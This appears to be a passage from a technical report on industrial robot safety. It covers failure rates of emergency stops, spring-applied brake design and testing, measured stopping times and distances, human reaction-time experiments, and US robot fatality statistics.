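Low failure rates become noticeable in a large fleet. A thousand robots that run all year accumulate 8.76 million hours. If each robot has one stop function at the upper limit of SIL 3 or PL e, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the plant should expect about 0.9 dangerous failures a year. At the limit of PL d, 10⁻⁶, it should expect about 9, and at the limit of PL c, 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 26. These figures are for functions that only just meet their level. Many have much lower rates, and at the example's 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, a thousand functions would have one dangerous failure in about 31 years.

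A dangerous failure of an emergency stop harms nobody until someone needs the stop, which may be years later. Suppose that the emergency stops in this fleet only just meet PL c, the default level in the new robot standard, and that staff test every button once a year. A failure then stays hidden for six months on average, so about 1.3% of the stops do not work at any given time. If each robot needs a real emergency stop once in ten years, the fleet needs 100 a year, and in one or two of those cases the robot keeps moving.

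Workers open gates so often that a protective stop is needed within an hour or so of failing, which leaves little time to find the fault. With 9 failures a year, the plant should expect about nine times a year when someone opens a gate and the robot behind it does not stop. Whether the person is hurt depends on where the arm is and how quickly the person notices.

These numbers cover only random hardware failures. They exclude systematic failures, which are mistakes in the design, programming, installation or use of the machine. A PFH of 10⁻⁸, for example, does not include the chance that an electrician connected the wrong wire. Control Techniques points out that software does not wear out or develop random faults, but can behave unexpectedly because nobody can test every combination of states. The commenter on the Analog Devices blog says the contribution of systematic failures to the rate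 is generally considered unquantifiable. The standards address these failures through requirements for design, review and testing.

Circuit diagnostics can catch some of these mistakes. If someone uses a jumper to hold an STO input of the Texas Instruments design at 24 volts, the test pulses disappear and the drive shuts down. But if a maintenance crew bridges the gate switch at the input of the safety controller, the controller receives a normal signal and sends normal pulses to the drive. The arm then keeps moving when the gate opens, even though every part of the STO circuit is working correctly.

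The failure-rate calculation also excludes deliberate changes. Someone who can load a new program into the safety controller, or change the parameter that activates a hardwired input, can disable a stop without damaging any component. IEC 62061 covers security in a clause separate from that calculation (IEC, 2024).

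## Spring-applied brakes: inspection and test evidence

Safe torque off can remove a motor's torque within milliseconds, after which only the brakes hold up a raised arm. Most robots have one brake in each motor, so there is no second brake to hold the joint if that one slips. ABB's *Safe troubleshooting* (2018) describes robots without working holding brakes as potentially lethal because the arm can collapse onto a person beneath it.

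### How the springs close the brake

In the most common design, a friction disc turns with the motor shaft between a fixed plate and a movable steel armature plate. Springs press the armature plate against the disc, and the friction lining stops the disc from turning. When current flows through a coil behind the armature plate, the magnetic field pulls the plate back against the springs and frees the disc. *ROBA-servostop Cobot*, a product page from the brake maker Mayr, describes a version for robot joints.

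When the current stops, the field collapses and the springs push the plate back. As with the emergency-stop loop, a power failure or a cut cable has the same effect as a stop command, so engineers call the design fail-safe.

That protection covers only the loss of current. If a fault keeps current flowing through the coil, the brake stays open even if its springs are sound. ABB's *Manipulator collapses on power down* (2021) lists a faulty brake and a faulty power supply to the brake as two possible causes when an arm works normally with its motors on but drops when they switch off. Technicians should check the brake's power supply while the motors are off.

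Some motors have permanent-magnet brakes, in which magnets instead of springs pull the plate closed and a coil cancels their field to release it. According to the trade article *Factors to consider when specifying brakes for robotic applications*, these brakes give more torque for their diameter than spring-applied brakes, but only spring-applied brakes are truly fail-safe. Bosch Rexroth's *Synchronous Servomotors MSK For Potentially Explosive Areas* says that overvoltage or excessive heat can permanently weaken the magnets, which supports the second point.

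### The drop before the brake grips

A brake needs time to close. SEW-Eurodrive's *Response time until brake application* allows up to 10 milliseconds for the electronics to cut the coil voltage, plus the brake's own switching time, during which the magnetic field decays and the plate crosses the gap. The speed of the decay depends on the wiring, and the company lists separate switching times for interrupting both the AC and DC sides of the coil circuit and for interrupting only the AC side.

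JLCMC's vendor guide *What Is a Servo Motor Brake and How Does It Work* puts typical closing times at tens of milliseconds. *Safety Brakes in Medical Robotics*, a Surgical Robotics Technology article promoting Mayr's brakes, gives "a few milliseconds" for magnetic actuation, a figure that may not include the time the brake needs to reach full torque.

If nothing supports a vertical axis during the delay, it falls freely. After a time *t* it has dropped ½*gt*² and is moving at *gt*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. After 50 milliseconds it has dropped 12 millimetres and is moving at 0.5 metres per second. After 150 milliseconds it has dropped 110 millimetres, nine times as far, and is moving at 1.5 metres per second.

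The brake then has to stop the load as well as hold it. If its torque is *k* times what is needed to hold the load, only the surplus slows the axis, so the axis travels a further distance equal to the first drop divided by *k* − 1. The table compares brakes with 2 and 1.3 times the holding torque.

| Delay | Drop during the delay | Further travel, twice the required torque | Further travel, 1.3 times the required torque |
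|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 12 mm | 12 mm | 41 mm |
| 150 milliseconds | 110 mm | 110 mm | 370 mm |

Real axes usually fall more slowly, because gravity must also accelerate the motor and gearbox, and friction helps the brake. The figures also assume an axis that starts at rest. One already descending at 1 metre per second would travel another 150 millimetres during the longer delay.

### Closing the brake before removing torque

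A drive can avoid most of this drop by closing the brake while the motor still holds the load. Drive makers call the brake-switching function safe brake control. Synapticon's *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* describes a sequence in which the drive cuts the brake's current, waits for a set delay and then applies safe torque off, so the motor and the brake briefly hold the load together.

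The installer has to match the delay to the brake. If the delay is too short, the axis drops until the brake grips. JLCMC identifies wrong timing as the most common cause of the brief drop users notice at power-off. If the delay is too long, a faulty drive can push against the closing brake. Synapticon advises using this sequence only at standstill or very low speed, because braking from high speed can damage the brake. A moving axis should first slow down under power, as in a category 1 stop.

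The sequence requires a working drive with power. In a power failure, the motor may lose its torque before the brake closes. For this case, Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* recommends a backup battery for the 24-volt control supply. The battery keeps the electronics running, so the drives can use the energy left in the moving arm and the capacitors to make a category 1 stop.

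### Pins and friction discs

Some lightweight robots use a pin brake. A solenoid (a coil that moves a metal part) holds a pin or catch clear of a toothed ring on the motor shaft. When the current stops, a spring pushes the pin or catch into the ring's path. Rainbow Robotics' *Brake System* describes such a brake on a robot arm.

A pin brake is simple, but the shaft can turn until the next tooth reaches the catch. In the test in Universal Robots' *Validate Joint Brake System*, technicians push a suspect joint in both directions, and a correctly engaged brake allows only 1 to 2 degrees of movement. That moves a tool 1.5 metres from the joint by 26 to 52 millimetres. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3 Arm* states that its arm, whose seven joints lock with bolts, also lowers by a few centimetres when the power goes off.

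A friction disc brake can grip at any angle, so it has almost no free movement. In Machine Design's *What Makes a Good Robot Joint for Cobots?*, joint maker Akribis Systems recommends disc brakes for surgical robots for this reason, although it also sells joints that use them.

A pin that instantly stopped a fast-turning shaft would send a heavy shock through the gearbox. *Joint for a Robot* (European Patent Office, 2016), a patent application, describes a joint that combines a catch with friction to avoid this. The solenoid's catch abruptly stops a ring on the motor shaft, but the shaft can still slip inside the ring while friction slows it. Such a joint can fail if the catch does not engage or the ring slips too easily. Pushing the joint gently by hand is a good test only of whether the catch has engaged.

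### The German insurers' guidance

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, developed its information sheet *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) with manufacturers and users of robots, especially in the car industry. The sheet warns that wear or oil can reduce a motor brake's torque below its rated value, so that the axis sinks or falls. It bases the protection on where people have to be.

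| Situation | Minimum protection against a falling axis |
|---|---|
| The axis waits in a safe position while someone works in the cell | An ordinary holding brake, with a locked guard |
| Only hands and arms reach under the axis, briefly | A holding brake that the control system tests regularly |
| People have to work underneath the axis in normal production | Redundant protection, for example a second brake, to PL c with safety category 3 |
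| Maintenance at or next to the axis | A support, a mechanical lock or a certified safe brake |

Two ordinary brakes are enough for a person loading parts under the axis, but not for a mechanic repairing it.

Where the insurers accept a single brake with testing, the test has to run automatically during normal operation, at least every 8 hours or once a shift. If a locked guard keeps people out, the machine may instead test the brake just before it unlocks the guard. When a test fails, the axis should move to a safe position if it still can, and the control system should signal that the brake needs repair. After the repair, the machine must not run until the brake has passed a new test. At commissioning, the manufacturer has to simulate a brake failure and check that the machine reacts correctly.

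This schedule is a compromise. Under ISO 13849-1, a tested single-channel system should run its test 100 times as often as people rely on the safety function. If a worker reaches under the axis 30 times a shift, that means 3,000 tests a shift. DGUV considers that many tests unnecessary, citing the accident history without giving figures, and accepts that designers then cannot use the standard's simplified method to calculate a performance level.

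### A static brake test, step by step

A static test applies a known torque to a closed brake and checks whether the shaft moves. In the test described in SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional description of the static brake test*, the motor produces the torque. No one is allowed in the danger zone, and a hoist needs buffers or similar protection in case the load falls. The drive first makes a short movement from a suitable test position.

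Next, the drive measures the load. In SEW-Eurodrive's *Step 2*, the brakes open, the motor holds the axis still, and the drive averages the torque this takes. If the result is outside the expected range, the load differs from the one the engineers planned for.

During the test, the brake closes and the motor pushes against it. The brake supplier ATEK gives the example of a 150-kilogram axis on a screw that moves it 10 millimetres per turn. Gravity puts a torque of about 2.3 newton-metres on the motor shaft. DGUV asks for a test torque of 1.3 times the load, or 3.0 newton-metres, so the motor has to add 0.7 newton-metres downward. The motor builds up this torque gradually, holds it for a set time and then reduces it.

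According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Step 3*, the brake passes if the shaft moved no more than the permitted amount plus the known play in the mechanism, and the drive actually delivered the torque. With two brakes, the drive tests each one while the other stays open, since a good brake would otherwise hide a bad one.

If an engineer set the 0.7 newton-metres to push upwards by mistake, the brake would carry only 1.6 newton-metres, and a brake that could hold 2 newton-metres, less than the load itself, would pass the test.

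The test also relies on the drive to measure its own torque, and SEW-Eurodrive notes that its safety electronics monitor the movement but not the torque values. In *Diagnostic coverage (DC)*, the company assumes that the test finds 90% of dangerous brake failures. It leaves the user to show that play in the shaft cannot hide a defective brake and, on motors without an SEW-Eurodrive safety brake, to rule out a break in the connection between the motor, the brake and the position sensor.

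*Brake testing* (2023) describes a simpler test for one ABB robot. The operator moves each axis to the position where gravity pulls hardest, switches off the motors and checks whether the axis stays in place. The brake carries the load once, without the extra 30%, so a brake with almost no margin left would pass. ABB recommends its automatic test routine for regular maintenance.

### Holding a load and stopping one

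A static test measures a brake's torque on a stationary shaft, but in an emergency the brake may have to stop a moving one. Holding and stopping depend on different kinds of friction, and Bosch Rexroth states that a brake's static holding torque is higher than its torque while the disc is sliding. DGUV therefore warns that passing a static test is not sufficient proof that a brake can stop the shaft in an emergency.

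Its sheet mentions only a "slightly extended overrun", but the effect can be large when a brake has little margin. If a brake just passes at 1.3 times the load and its torque is 20% lower when sliding, it supplies 1.04 times the load, leaving 4% of the load torque to slow the axis. After a 12-millimetre drop, the axis would travel about another 300 millimetres before stopping. If the sliding torque were 25% lower, the brake would supply less than the load requires and could not stop the fall. Gearbox friction would help, but the static test alone cannot show which case applies.

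DGUV prefers category 1 stops for this reason, so that the motors slow the robot and the brakes only hold it. This also reduces brake wear. Beckhoff's *Holding brake* rates the brakes in one range of motors for more than 10 million switching cycles but at most 2,000 emergency stops from 3,000 revolutions per minute. A plant that pressed the emergency stop on a moving robot at the end of every shift, three times a day, could reach that limit in less than two years.

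Some robots have a dynamic brake test. Beckhoff's *Calling a brake test* describes the one on KUKA robots, in which the arm accelerates to a set speed and the controller then applies the brake. The result distinguishes a defective brake from one that still works but has reached its wear limit. If a brake is defective, the robot moves directly to a parking position where it can sag without endangering anyone. A dynamic test is much closer to braking in an emergency than a static test is, but each test wears the brake slightly and covers only the speed, load and position at which it runs.

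A brake is effective only if the joint is also intact. Universal Robots told customers in a 2025 safety notice, *Software improvement to improve detection of mechanical damage*, that a software fault could make its UR20 and UR30 robots stop too harshly under extreme conditions. Damage from these stops could build up until the joint failed catastrophically.

### When switching off is the hazard

Removing power is the safe response to most faults, but Universal Robots' *Finding the Faulty Joint* describes an exception on the UR20. If the robot detects that a brake has probably not engaged, the motor may be all that is holding the joint, and the arm may slide down when power is removed. The company tells operators to make sure that nobody and nothing underneath can be harmed before they switch the robot off.

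An emergency stop that ends by removing power would also let a suspended load fall if the brake could not hold it. The person at the button would have to consider whether anyone was under the load, although ISO 13850 calls for designs that spare people that decision. Without a second brake or a mechanical support, the circuit cannot put the machine in a safe state.

The robot blocks further movement until someone has inspected the brake. Universal Robots' *C350 Failed brake system* includes an error for a joint that drifts while in this condition. The network interface that other software uses to query the robot returns the brake error for every request. A supervising program that mistakes this for a crash and restarts the robot could drop the arm.

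### Ratings and the missing field record

Motor and robot makers largely agree with the insurers about ordinary built-in motor brakes. Yaskawa's *SERVOPACK Holding Brake* limits them to holding an axis that has already stopped. Schneider Electric tells designers not to treat the internal brake as a safety device and to allow for its failure. Beckhoff rules out relying on permanent-magnet brakes alone to protect people.

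Brake makers describe their products more confidently. In Industrial Technology's *Intelligent monitoring of brakes for vertical axes*, Mayr recommends fail-safe brakes as the first choice for vertical axes and says that the German insurers have certified one as a well-tried component. The company uses a test stand that drops weights at different speeds before the brake catches them. Mayr is mostly describing separate safety brakes, which DGUV also accepts, even for maintenance, so these claims do not carry over to a robot with only ordinary motor brakes.

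The drive maker Kollmorgen disagrees with the insurers about ordinary brakes. Its *Efficient and effective risk management for vertical axes* accepts that they are not safety components, but claims that a drive that controls and tests a single brake can achieve PL d. The company sells such drives. With one test per shift and frequent access, PL d would have to be shown by a calculation other than the simplified one that DGUV ruled out. Kollmorgen's argument for testing is sound for gradual faults. A brake has several springs, which are unlikely to break all at once, so its torque should decline slowly enough for a test to catch it. Oil on the lining may give less warning.

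Reliability figures for brakes start from a value called B10d, the number of operations after which 10% of brakes have failed dangerously. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety Characteristics for BE.. Brake* (2010) gives 16 million for its smallest brake and 250,000 for its largest. A medium-sized one has a B10d of 3 million. If it operates every 87 seconds around the clock for 300 days a year, it makes about 298,000 operations a year, and the mean time to a dangerous failure is

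3,000,000 / (0.1 × 298,000) ≈ 100 years

At one operation every 25 seconds, the figure falls to 29 years. A figure of 100 years corresponds to about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, roughly 300 times the rate of the two-channel STO circuit calculated earlier. Without credit for testing, the brake therefore accounts for most of the failure rate of a stop that has to hold a load.

SEW-Eurodrive states that this figure covers only the mechanical movement of the plate, so it excludes lining wear, one of the main faults behind the insurers' testing rule. ATEK explains that B10d values come from life tests or standard tables, so the figure is not a count of failures in factories.

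Neither the insurers' sheet nor any of these manuals reports how many brakes have slipped in service. In the ABB user forum thread *IRB2400/16 Joint falling after Deadman release*, Federico described a joint that fell 4 to 5 centimetres each time he released the enabling switch, with no error on the screen. Another user attributed this to a slipping brake. If that is right, a brake can slip without the controller reporting it.

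### Freeing a trapped person

A working brake can also hold a robot arm against someone. ABB robots have buttons that release the brakes, and ABB's *Emergency release of the robot's arm* tells rescuers to check first that releasing them will not make the arm's weight press harder on the trapped person. People can move a small arm by hand, but a large one may need an overhead crane.

Franka Robotics supplies an unlocking tool that must stay within reach of the robot. The rescuer presses the emergency stop, supports the arm and inserts the tool into an opening at each joint that needs to move. The part of the arm beyond that joint can fall as soon as the tool goes in. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the rescuer should skip the tool and push the arm away by force. The joint locks are weak enough for a person to overcome, though doing so overloads and damages the joints. With a heavier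 robot, a rescuer without a crane may be unable to lift the arm, and releasing the brakes could make the injury worse.

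## Measured stopping times of robots and of people

To place a fence or a light curtain, an engineer needs to know how long the whole arm keeps moving after a stop signal and how far it travels. Robot makers measure both and publish the results. A brake test doesn't provide this information, because it checks one joint against a known torque. An emergency stop also depends on how long a person takes to notice the danger and reach the button. There is much less evidence on this, and most of it comes from a few experiments in the 1980s.

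### How makers measure a stop

Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop*, a page from a robot manual, defines stopping time as the time from the stop signal to a complete standstill, and stopping distance as the angle the joint turns through in that time. Both figures therefore include the delays in the electronics and the brakes as well as the slowing.

ISO 10218-1 prescribes the method for measuring robot stopping times. It was in Annex B of the 2011 edition, on which many published figures are still based, and is now in Annex H, which is normative (ISO, 2025). According to ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for its small IRB 1090 robot, the test moves axes 1, 2 and 3 one at a time. These axes are nearest the base and move the most weight. The maker tests each axis with speed, load and reach at 33, 66 and 100% of their maximum, which gives 27 combinations per axis.

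Doosan Robotics' *Measurement methods and conditions* describes stopping the base joint as it turns horizontally, and the shoulder and elbow as they move down, when gravity makes stopping harder. The company tests the elbow only at maximum reach, which leaves nine combinations.

A working robot usually moves several joints together, and ABB warns that it can then take longer and travel farther to stop than in a single-axis test. An axis that is speeding up when the stop signal arrives continues to accelerate during the short delay before the stop begins. Suppose a tool is moving at 1 metre per second and accelerating at 10 metres per second squared. A delay of 50 milliseconds brings it to 1.5 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the arm then needs 2.25 times as much distance to brake.

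Figures from different makers are hard to compare. Yaskawa gives mean values for category 0 stops, so many real stops will be longer, and it derives these values from a mixture of tests and simulation. Doosan Robotics gives worst-case values. The tables attached to Universal Robots' *What is CB3 Stop performance categories?* come from measurements on physical robots. The graphs in Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* hold only for particular settings of acceleration and other parameters.

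Nearly all of these figures also assume that nothing has failed. When an opened safeguard triggers the stop, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* tells designers to allow for a single failure by adding 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and assuming that each axis moves until it hits its mechanical end stop.

### Category 0 and category 1 on the same arm

ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 1200 gives figures for both kinds of stop on the same robot. The version in the table can carry 7 kilograms and reach 0.7 metres. ABB tested it at maximum speed, with the arm fully stretched out and carrying its maximum load, moving one axis at a time.

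| Axis | Category 0 | Category 1 | Mains power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 0.23 s, 36° | 0.43 s, 75° | 0.25 s, 49° |
| 2 (shoulder) | 0.24 s, 28° | 0.40 s, 46° | 0.22 s, 29° |
| 3 (elbow) | 0.21 s, 22° | 0.40 s, 34° | 0.31 s, 34° |

The category 0 stop is shorter on every axis. When the base swings, a tool 0.7 metres out travels about 44 centimetres in the category 0 stop and 92 centimetres in the category 1 stop. The earlier worked example gave the opposite result because it assumed that motors slow an arm harder than brakes do, which is not true of this robot.

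The gap between category 0 and category 1 stopping times varies between models. On a longer-reach version of the IRB 1200, the elbow takes 0.34 seconds to stop in category 0 and 0.36 in category 1. For a palletising robot that lifts 450 kilograms and reaches 3.2 metres, ABB gives 0.75 seconds and 32.9 degrees for a category 0 stop of the base, and 1.19 seconds and 54.3 degrees for category 1. At full reach, the load travels about 1.8 metres in a category 0 stop and 3 metres in a category 1 stop.

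The powered stop is probably longer for two reasons. ABB's category 1 figures are for what it calls a program stop, which a motion controller may make gentle to spare the gearboxes and keep the joints in step. The slowing also seems to start later or more softly, since axis 1 averages 174 degrees per second over the category 1 stop and 157 over the category 0 stop, from the same top speed. A more abrupt category 1 stop might reduce the difference.

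The tool's direction is less predictable during the shorter stop because each joint brakes separately. In the table, the base turns another 36 degrees and the elbow only 22, so if both joints were moving at full speed, the tool could hit someone standing clear of its planned path. ABB notes that the robot deviates less from its path in a category 1 stop.

A category 0 stop is less repeatable than a category 1 stop. ABB says that category 0 distances vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints. Both change over a robot's life and differ between robots of the same model. In a category 1 stop, the controller measures the joint's speed and adjusts the motor torque to follow a set curve, which evens out most of these differences. ABB therefore cautions that category 0 isn't necessarily the worst case, since load, speed, application and wear all matter. Universal Robots' *Testing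 Stopping Performance* recommends periodic tests, because if an arm starts taking longer to stop, its safeguards may need to be moved. The exception is an installation that relies on the robot's own limits on stopping time and distance, which the arm monitors continuously.

ABB's *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* describes software the company sells to predict where a particular arm will come to rest. Engineers have traditionally oversized robot cells because speed, payload and inertia can carry an arm out of its safety zone, "sometimes by several meters". ABB claims that exact simulation removes the need for such margins and can shrink a cell by up to 25%. This is plausible for a category 1 stop on a healthy robot. For a category 0 stop, it is hard to reconcile with ABB's own caution about brakes and friction, since a simulation cannot determine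 how worn the brakes in a particular arm have become.

### How much room a stop needs

A safeguard has to stop the robot before a person reaches it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. A person walking at that speed covers 1.9 metres in the 1.19 seconds that the palletising robot needs for its category 1 stop, so a light curtain has to stand at least that far outside the arm's range.

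Some installations have no fence. Instead, sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or stops when the gap becomes too small. This method is called speed and separation monitoring. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, by Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described a set-up for evaluating the method at a time when an ISO working group was dealing with robots that share space with people. Such work requires braking trials because the monitor must account for how far the arm will travel after a stop command.

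The required gap is the distance the person walks during the stop plus the distance the robot moves. If the small ABB arm and a person are moving straight towards each other, the gap has to be at least 0.8 metres for a category 0 stop and 1.6 metres for category 1. For the palletising robot, the figures are 3.0 and 4.9 metres. Sensor delays and measurement errors increase these distances. With a large robot at full speed, the method therefore needs nearly as much floor as a fence would enclose, so the robot has to slow down as people approach.

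### What the stop buttons and inputs are called

An installer needs to know which stop category an input triggers before using any of these figures, and the name on the terminal is an unreliable guide. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) compared three robots and found that the makers' stops did not exactly match the categories in the standard.

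On the Universal Robots UR10e, the emergency stop is a category 1 stop that keeps to the programmed path, and the "safeguard stop" is category 2. Only the robot itself can start a category 0 stop, which it does when it exceeds a limit or detects a fault. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit is one such fault. Pressing the button therefore produces a different stop from cutting its cable, with a different stopping distance. KUKA's small LBR iiwa offers category 0, category 1 and a path-keeping category 1, whereas KUKA's 255-kilogram Cybertech accepted only the path-keeping category 1 and category 2 from the researchers' sensor.

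The choice affects how hard a robot hits. The researchers drove the arms into a force gauge that imitated the back of a hand, at speeds from 0.2 to 0.7 metres per second, and took 2,250 measurements. In some runs a pressure-sensitive pad on the arm triggered a stop on contact. In others the pad served only as padding or was removed.

With the gauge fixed in place, like a hand against a table, the type of stop strongly affected the peak force. On the UR10e, a pad lowered it by an average of 10% compared with the bare arm when connected to the safeguard stop, and by 56% when connected to the emergency stop. The controller reacted about equally fast to both, so the difference came from how the arm braked. On the iiwa, with its own torque sensing set to trigger a category 1 stop, a pad that triggered category 0 cut the force by 67%, compared with about 35% for either version of category 1.

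When the gauge could slide away, the type of stop made no difference because the impact was over before braking could have any effect. Padding lowered the peak by around 40 to 46%, whether or not it also triggered a stop.

The abrupt stop has drawbacks. After an emergency stop, the UR10e kept pressing on the gauge, though with less than the 140 newtons allowed for a trapped hand. After a safeguard stop, it bounced back and released the gauge. Blue Danube Robotics, which makes the pads, advises against using them with category 0 because frequent hard stops could damage the robot. Two members of the team worked for the company, so the case for padding deserves some caution. The comparison between stop types doesn't favour the company in the same way, since the stop it recommends for the UR10e performed worse.

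The heavy Cybertech was measured only once per setting. In one direction, its force exceeded the gauge's 500-newton limit at speeds above 0.3 metres per second, even with a pad triggering the stop. That speed is slightly above the 0.25 metres per second that the robot standards allow for work close to a moving arm.

### Volunteers at the button

The times given so far start at the stop signal. When a person has to give that signal, the total is longer. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, divided this total into the time a person takes to perceive the robot's movement, decide and move a hand, followed by the controller's delay and the braking time.

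Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, proposed a formula for each of the human parts. Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the movement is slow or hard to see. For the hand they used Fitts' law, an established rule that relates the time of a reach to its distance *D* and the size of the target *S*:

*T* = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

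where *I* is about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 4 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres from the hand, the logarithm is 3 and the reach takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds. The formula covers only a movement of the hand. If the button is 5 metres away, the person has to walk there first, which takes about three seconds.

The decision is harder to model. The researchers used signal detection theory, which treats the operator as someone who sees an ambiguous movement and presses only if the evidence of danger passes a threshold. For the best possible decision, that threshold is

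β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *d*)

Here *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, *a* the value of leaving a safe movement alone, *c* the loss from stopping one, *b* the loss from missing a dangerous movement, and *d* the value of stopping it. The operator waits for more evidence when danger is rarer and when a false alarm does more harm. If one movement in a million is dangerous, the first factor is about a million. Helander and colleagues note that people adjust their threshold less than the theory predicts, but warn that pressure to keep the line moving can push the threshold too high. Under ISO 13850, the person at the button should not have to weigh these consequences.

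In a pilot experiment, nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move back and forth in a straight line, 20 to 30 times per trial. They hit a palm button whenever the arm overshot its target, which happened three times in each trial.

| Arm speed | Mean overrun | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 6 cm | about 0.40 s |
| 25 cm/s | about 7.5 cm | about 0.31 s |
| 45 cm/s | 10.9 cm | about 0.25 s |

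People reacted faster to a faster arm, presumably because the overshoot was easier to see, so tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun. That is reassuring about slow speeds, but reaction time can't keep falling, because perception and hand movement each need a minimum time. Once it stops falling, the overrun grows in proportion to the speed.

A 1984 Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which Helander and colleagues summarise, came closer to a real accident. Each volunteer pressed a button on a teach pendant, the hand-held unit that people use to program a robot, to make the arm rise. The arm moved towards the volunteer instead, as if the volunteer had pressed the wrong button. Volunteers took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop, and the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds, so one standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds. A bell curve with those values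 would put more than one reaction in ten below zero seconds, so the real distribution must have had a long tail of slow responses. The share of people slower than 1.42 seconds is probably higher than the 2% a bell curve would give.

*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989), a doctoral thesis, tested how five students and four industrial workers responded to unexpected robot movements. The robot travelled further before they responded when it moved faster, when they were doing a more demanding task at the same time, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was as dim as 10 lux. Above 100 lux, more light made no difference.

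The location of the button matters much less. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) measured only the reach, from the moment a volunteer's fingers left a touch pad to the moment they pressed the stop. Twelve men each made 60 stops with two sizes of button in ten positions. The average times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a half-inch button on its left side. A robot moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in the difference between those times. In the Japanese experiment, the difference between an average and a slow response amounted to 22 centimetres. Collins's advice to use larger buttons on the front is still sensible and inexpensive.

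Some people do not press the stop button at all. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes a test in which nine men aged 20 to 30 faced a General Electric P-50 robot, the model Collins also used. The experimenters recorded how far the arm overran and how often the men failed to respond to an unexpected movement. These failures have no reaction time, so an average over button presses leaves out the most dangerous outcomes.

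The samples were small, with nine participants in each of three studies and twelve in another, and nearly all of the volunteers whose sex the researchers reported were young or middle-aged men. If one person in twenty freezes when a robot lunges, a group of nine has a 63% chance of containing no such person. The experiments also made the task easier than it would be in a factory. Collins told his volunteers that the robot malfunctioned often, let them practise 20 stops and put them behind a plywood barrier. Helander's volunteers watched the same stroke repeatedly, and 10 to 15% of the strokes went wrong, so they had good reason to be ready. A worker busy with another job, beside a robot whose movements change from one cycle to the next, would probably take longer to react.

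### From reaction time to distance

The distance the arm travels before someone presses the button is its speed multiplied by the reaction time. The table uses the Japanese figures and adds the robot's braking distance, assuming the robot slows at 4 metres per second squared, as in the earlier casting arm example.

| Tool speed | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
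| 0.14 m/s | 7 cm | 20 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 13 cm | 36 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 1 m/s | 53 cm | 142 cm | 13 cm |
| 2 m/s | 106 cm | 284 cm | 50 cm |

At slow speed, the person's reaction time accounts for almost all of the stopping distance, so better brakes would barely shorten it. Lowering the speed helps, but the right limit was in dispute in the 1980s. The American and international limit was already 25 centimetres per second, which Helander and colleagues called "clearly arbitrary". The Japanese safety association set 14, because someone programming a robot may have their face 20 to 30 centimetres from it. At 14 centimetres per second, the arm travels 20 centimetres before stopping if the person reacts slowly, which just about keeps it off the face. At 25 centimetres per second, it stops in time if the person's reaction is average but not if it is slow. Beauchamp recommended 17 centimetres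 per second for robots without a dead-man switch. With the Japanese figures, that gives a stopping distance of 24 centimetres, in the middle of the 20 to 30 centimetre range.

The 2025 standards keep the 25-centimetre limit. An enabling switch, the modern form of the dead-man switch, makes the limit easier to justify because the person only has to let go or, on common three-position types, squeeze harder. They don't have to reach for a stop button, but they still need time to notice the danger and decide to act.

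No such adjustment is enough at full production speed. At 2 metres per second, the casting arm travels about 1.6 metres between starting a wrong movement and stopping if the person reacts in average time, and more than 3 metres if the person reacts slowly. It would hit anyone within its reach before the stop took effect. A hand-pressed stop therefore cannot be the first defence at this speed, and ISO 13850 treats it only as a complement to safeguards.

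The emergency stop button is more useful against a danger that lasts longer than a second or two, such as a machine that has caught someone's sleeve, a load slipping out of a gripper, or an arm about to repeat a stroke that has already hit somebody. In such cases, a stop after three seconds can still prevent a worse injury if somebody is there to press the button.

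## Accident and incident records

Workers hurt in real accidents usually expected the robot to stay still or keep to its routine, unlike the volunteers in the reaction-time experiments. Accident records show which robots hurt people and what those people were doing, but rarely whether anyone pressed an emergency stop. That detail has to come from investigators' reports on single accidents, which are far fewer.

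### Deaths and injuries

The US government keeps a census of fatal work injuries, compiled from death certificates, medical examiners' reports and similar documents. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) used this census to count 41 deaths involving robots over those 26 years. The census has no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided" and then read each match. This method excluded descriptions that said "manipulator" instead or were too short to show that a robot was involved, and Layne believes the count is too low.

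Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile ones for 7. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Manufacturing accounted for 32 deaths, 12 of them in plants making vehicles and other transport equipment.

The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot have probably fallen. This inference is rough because many of those robots went to other countries. However, the early descriptions were shorter, so more deaths were probably missed in the early years, which would make the true trend better than the recorded one.

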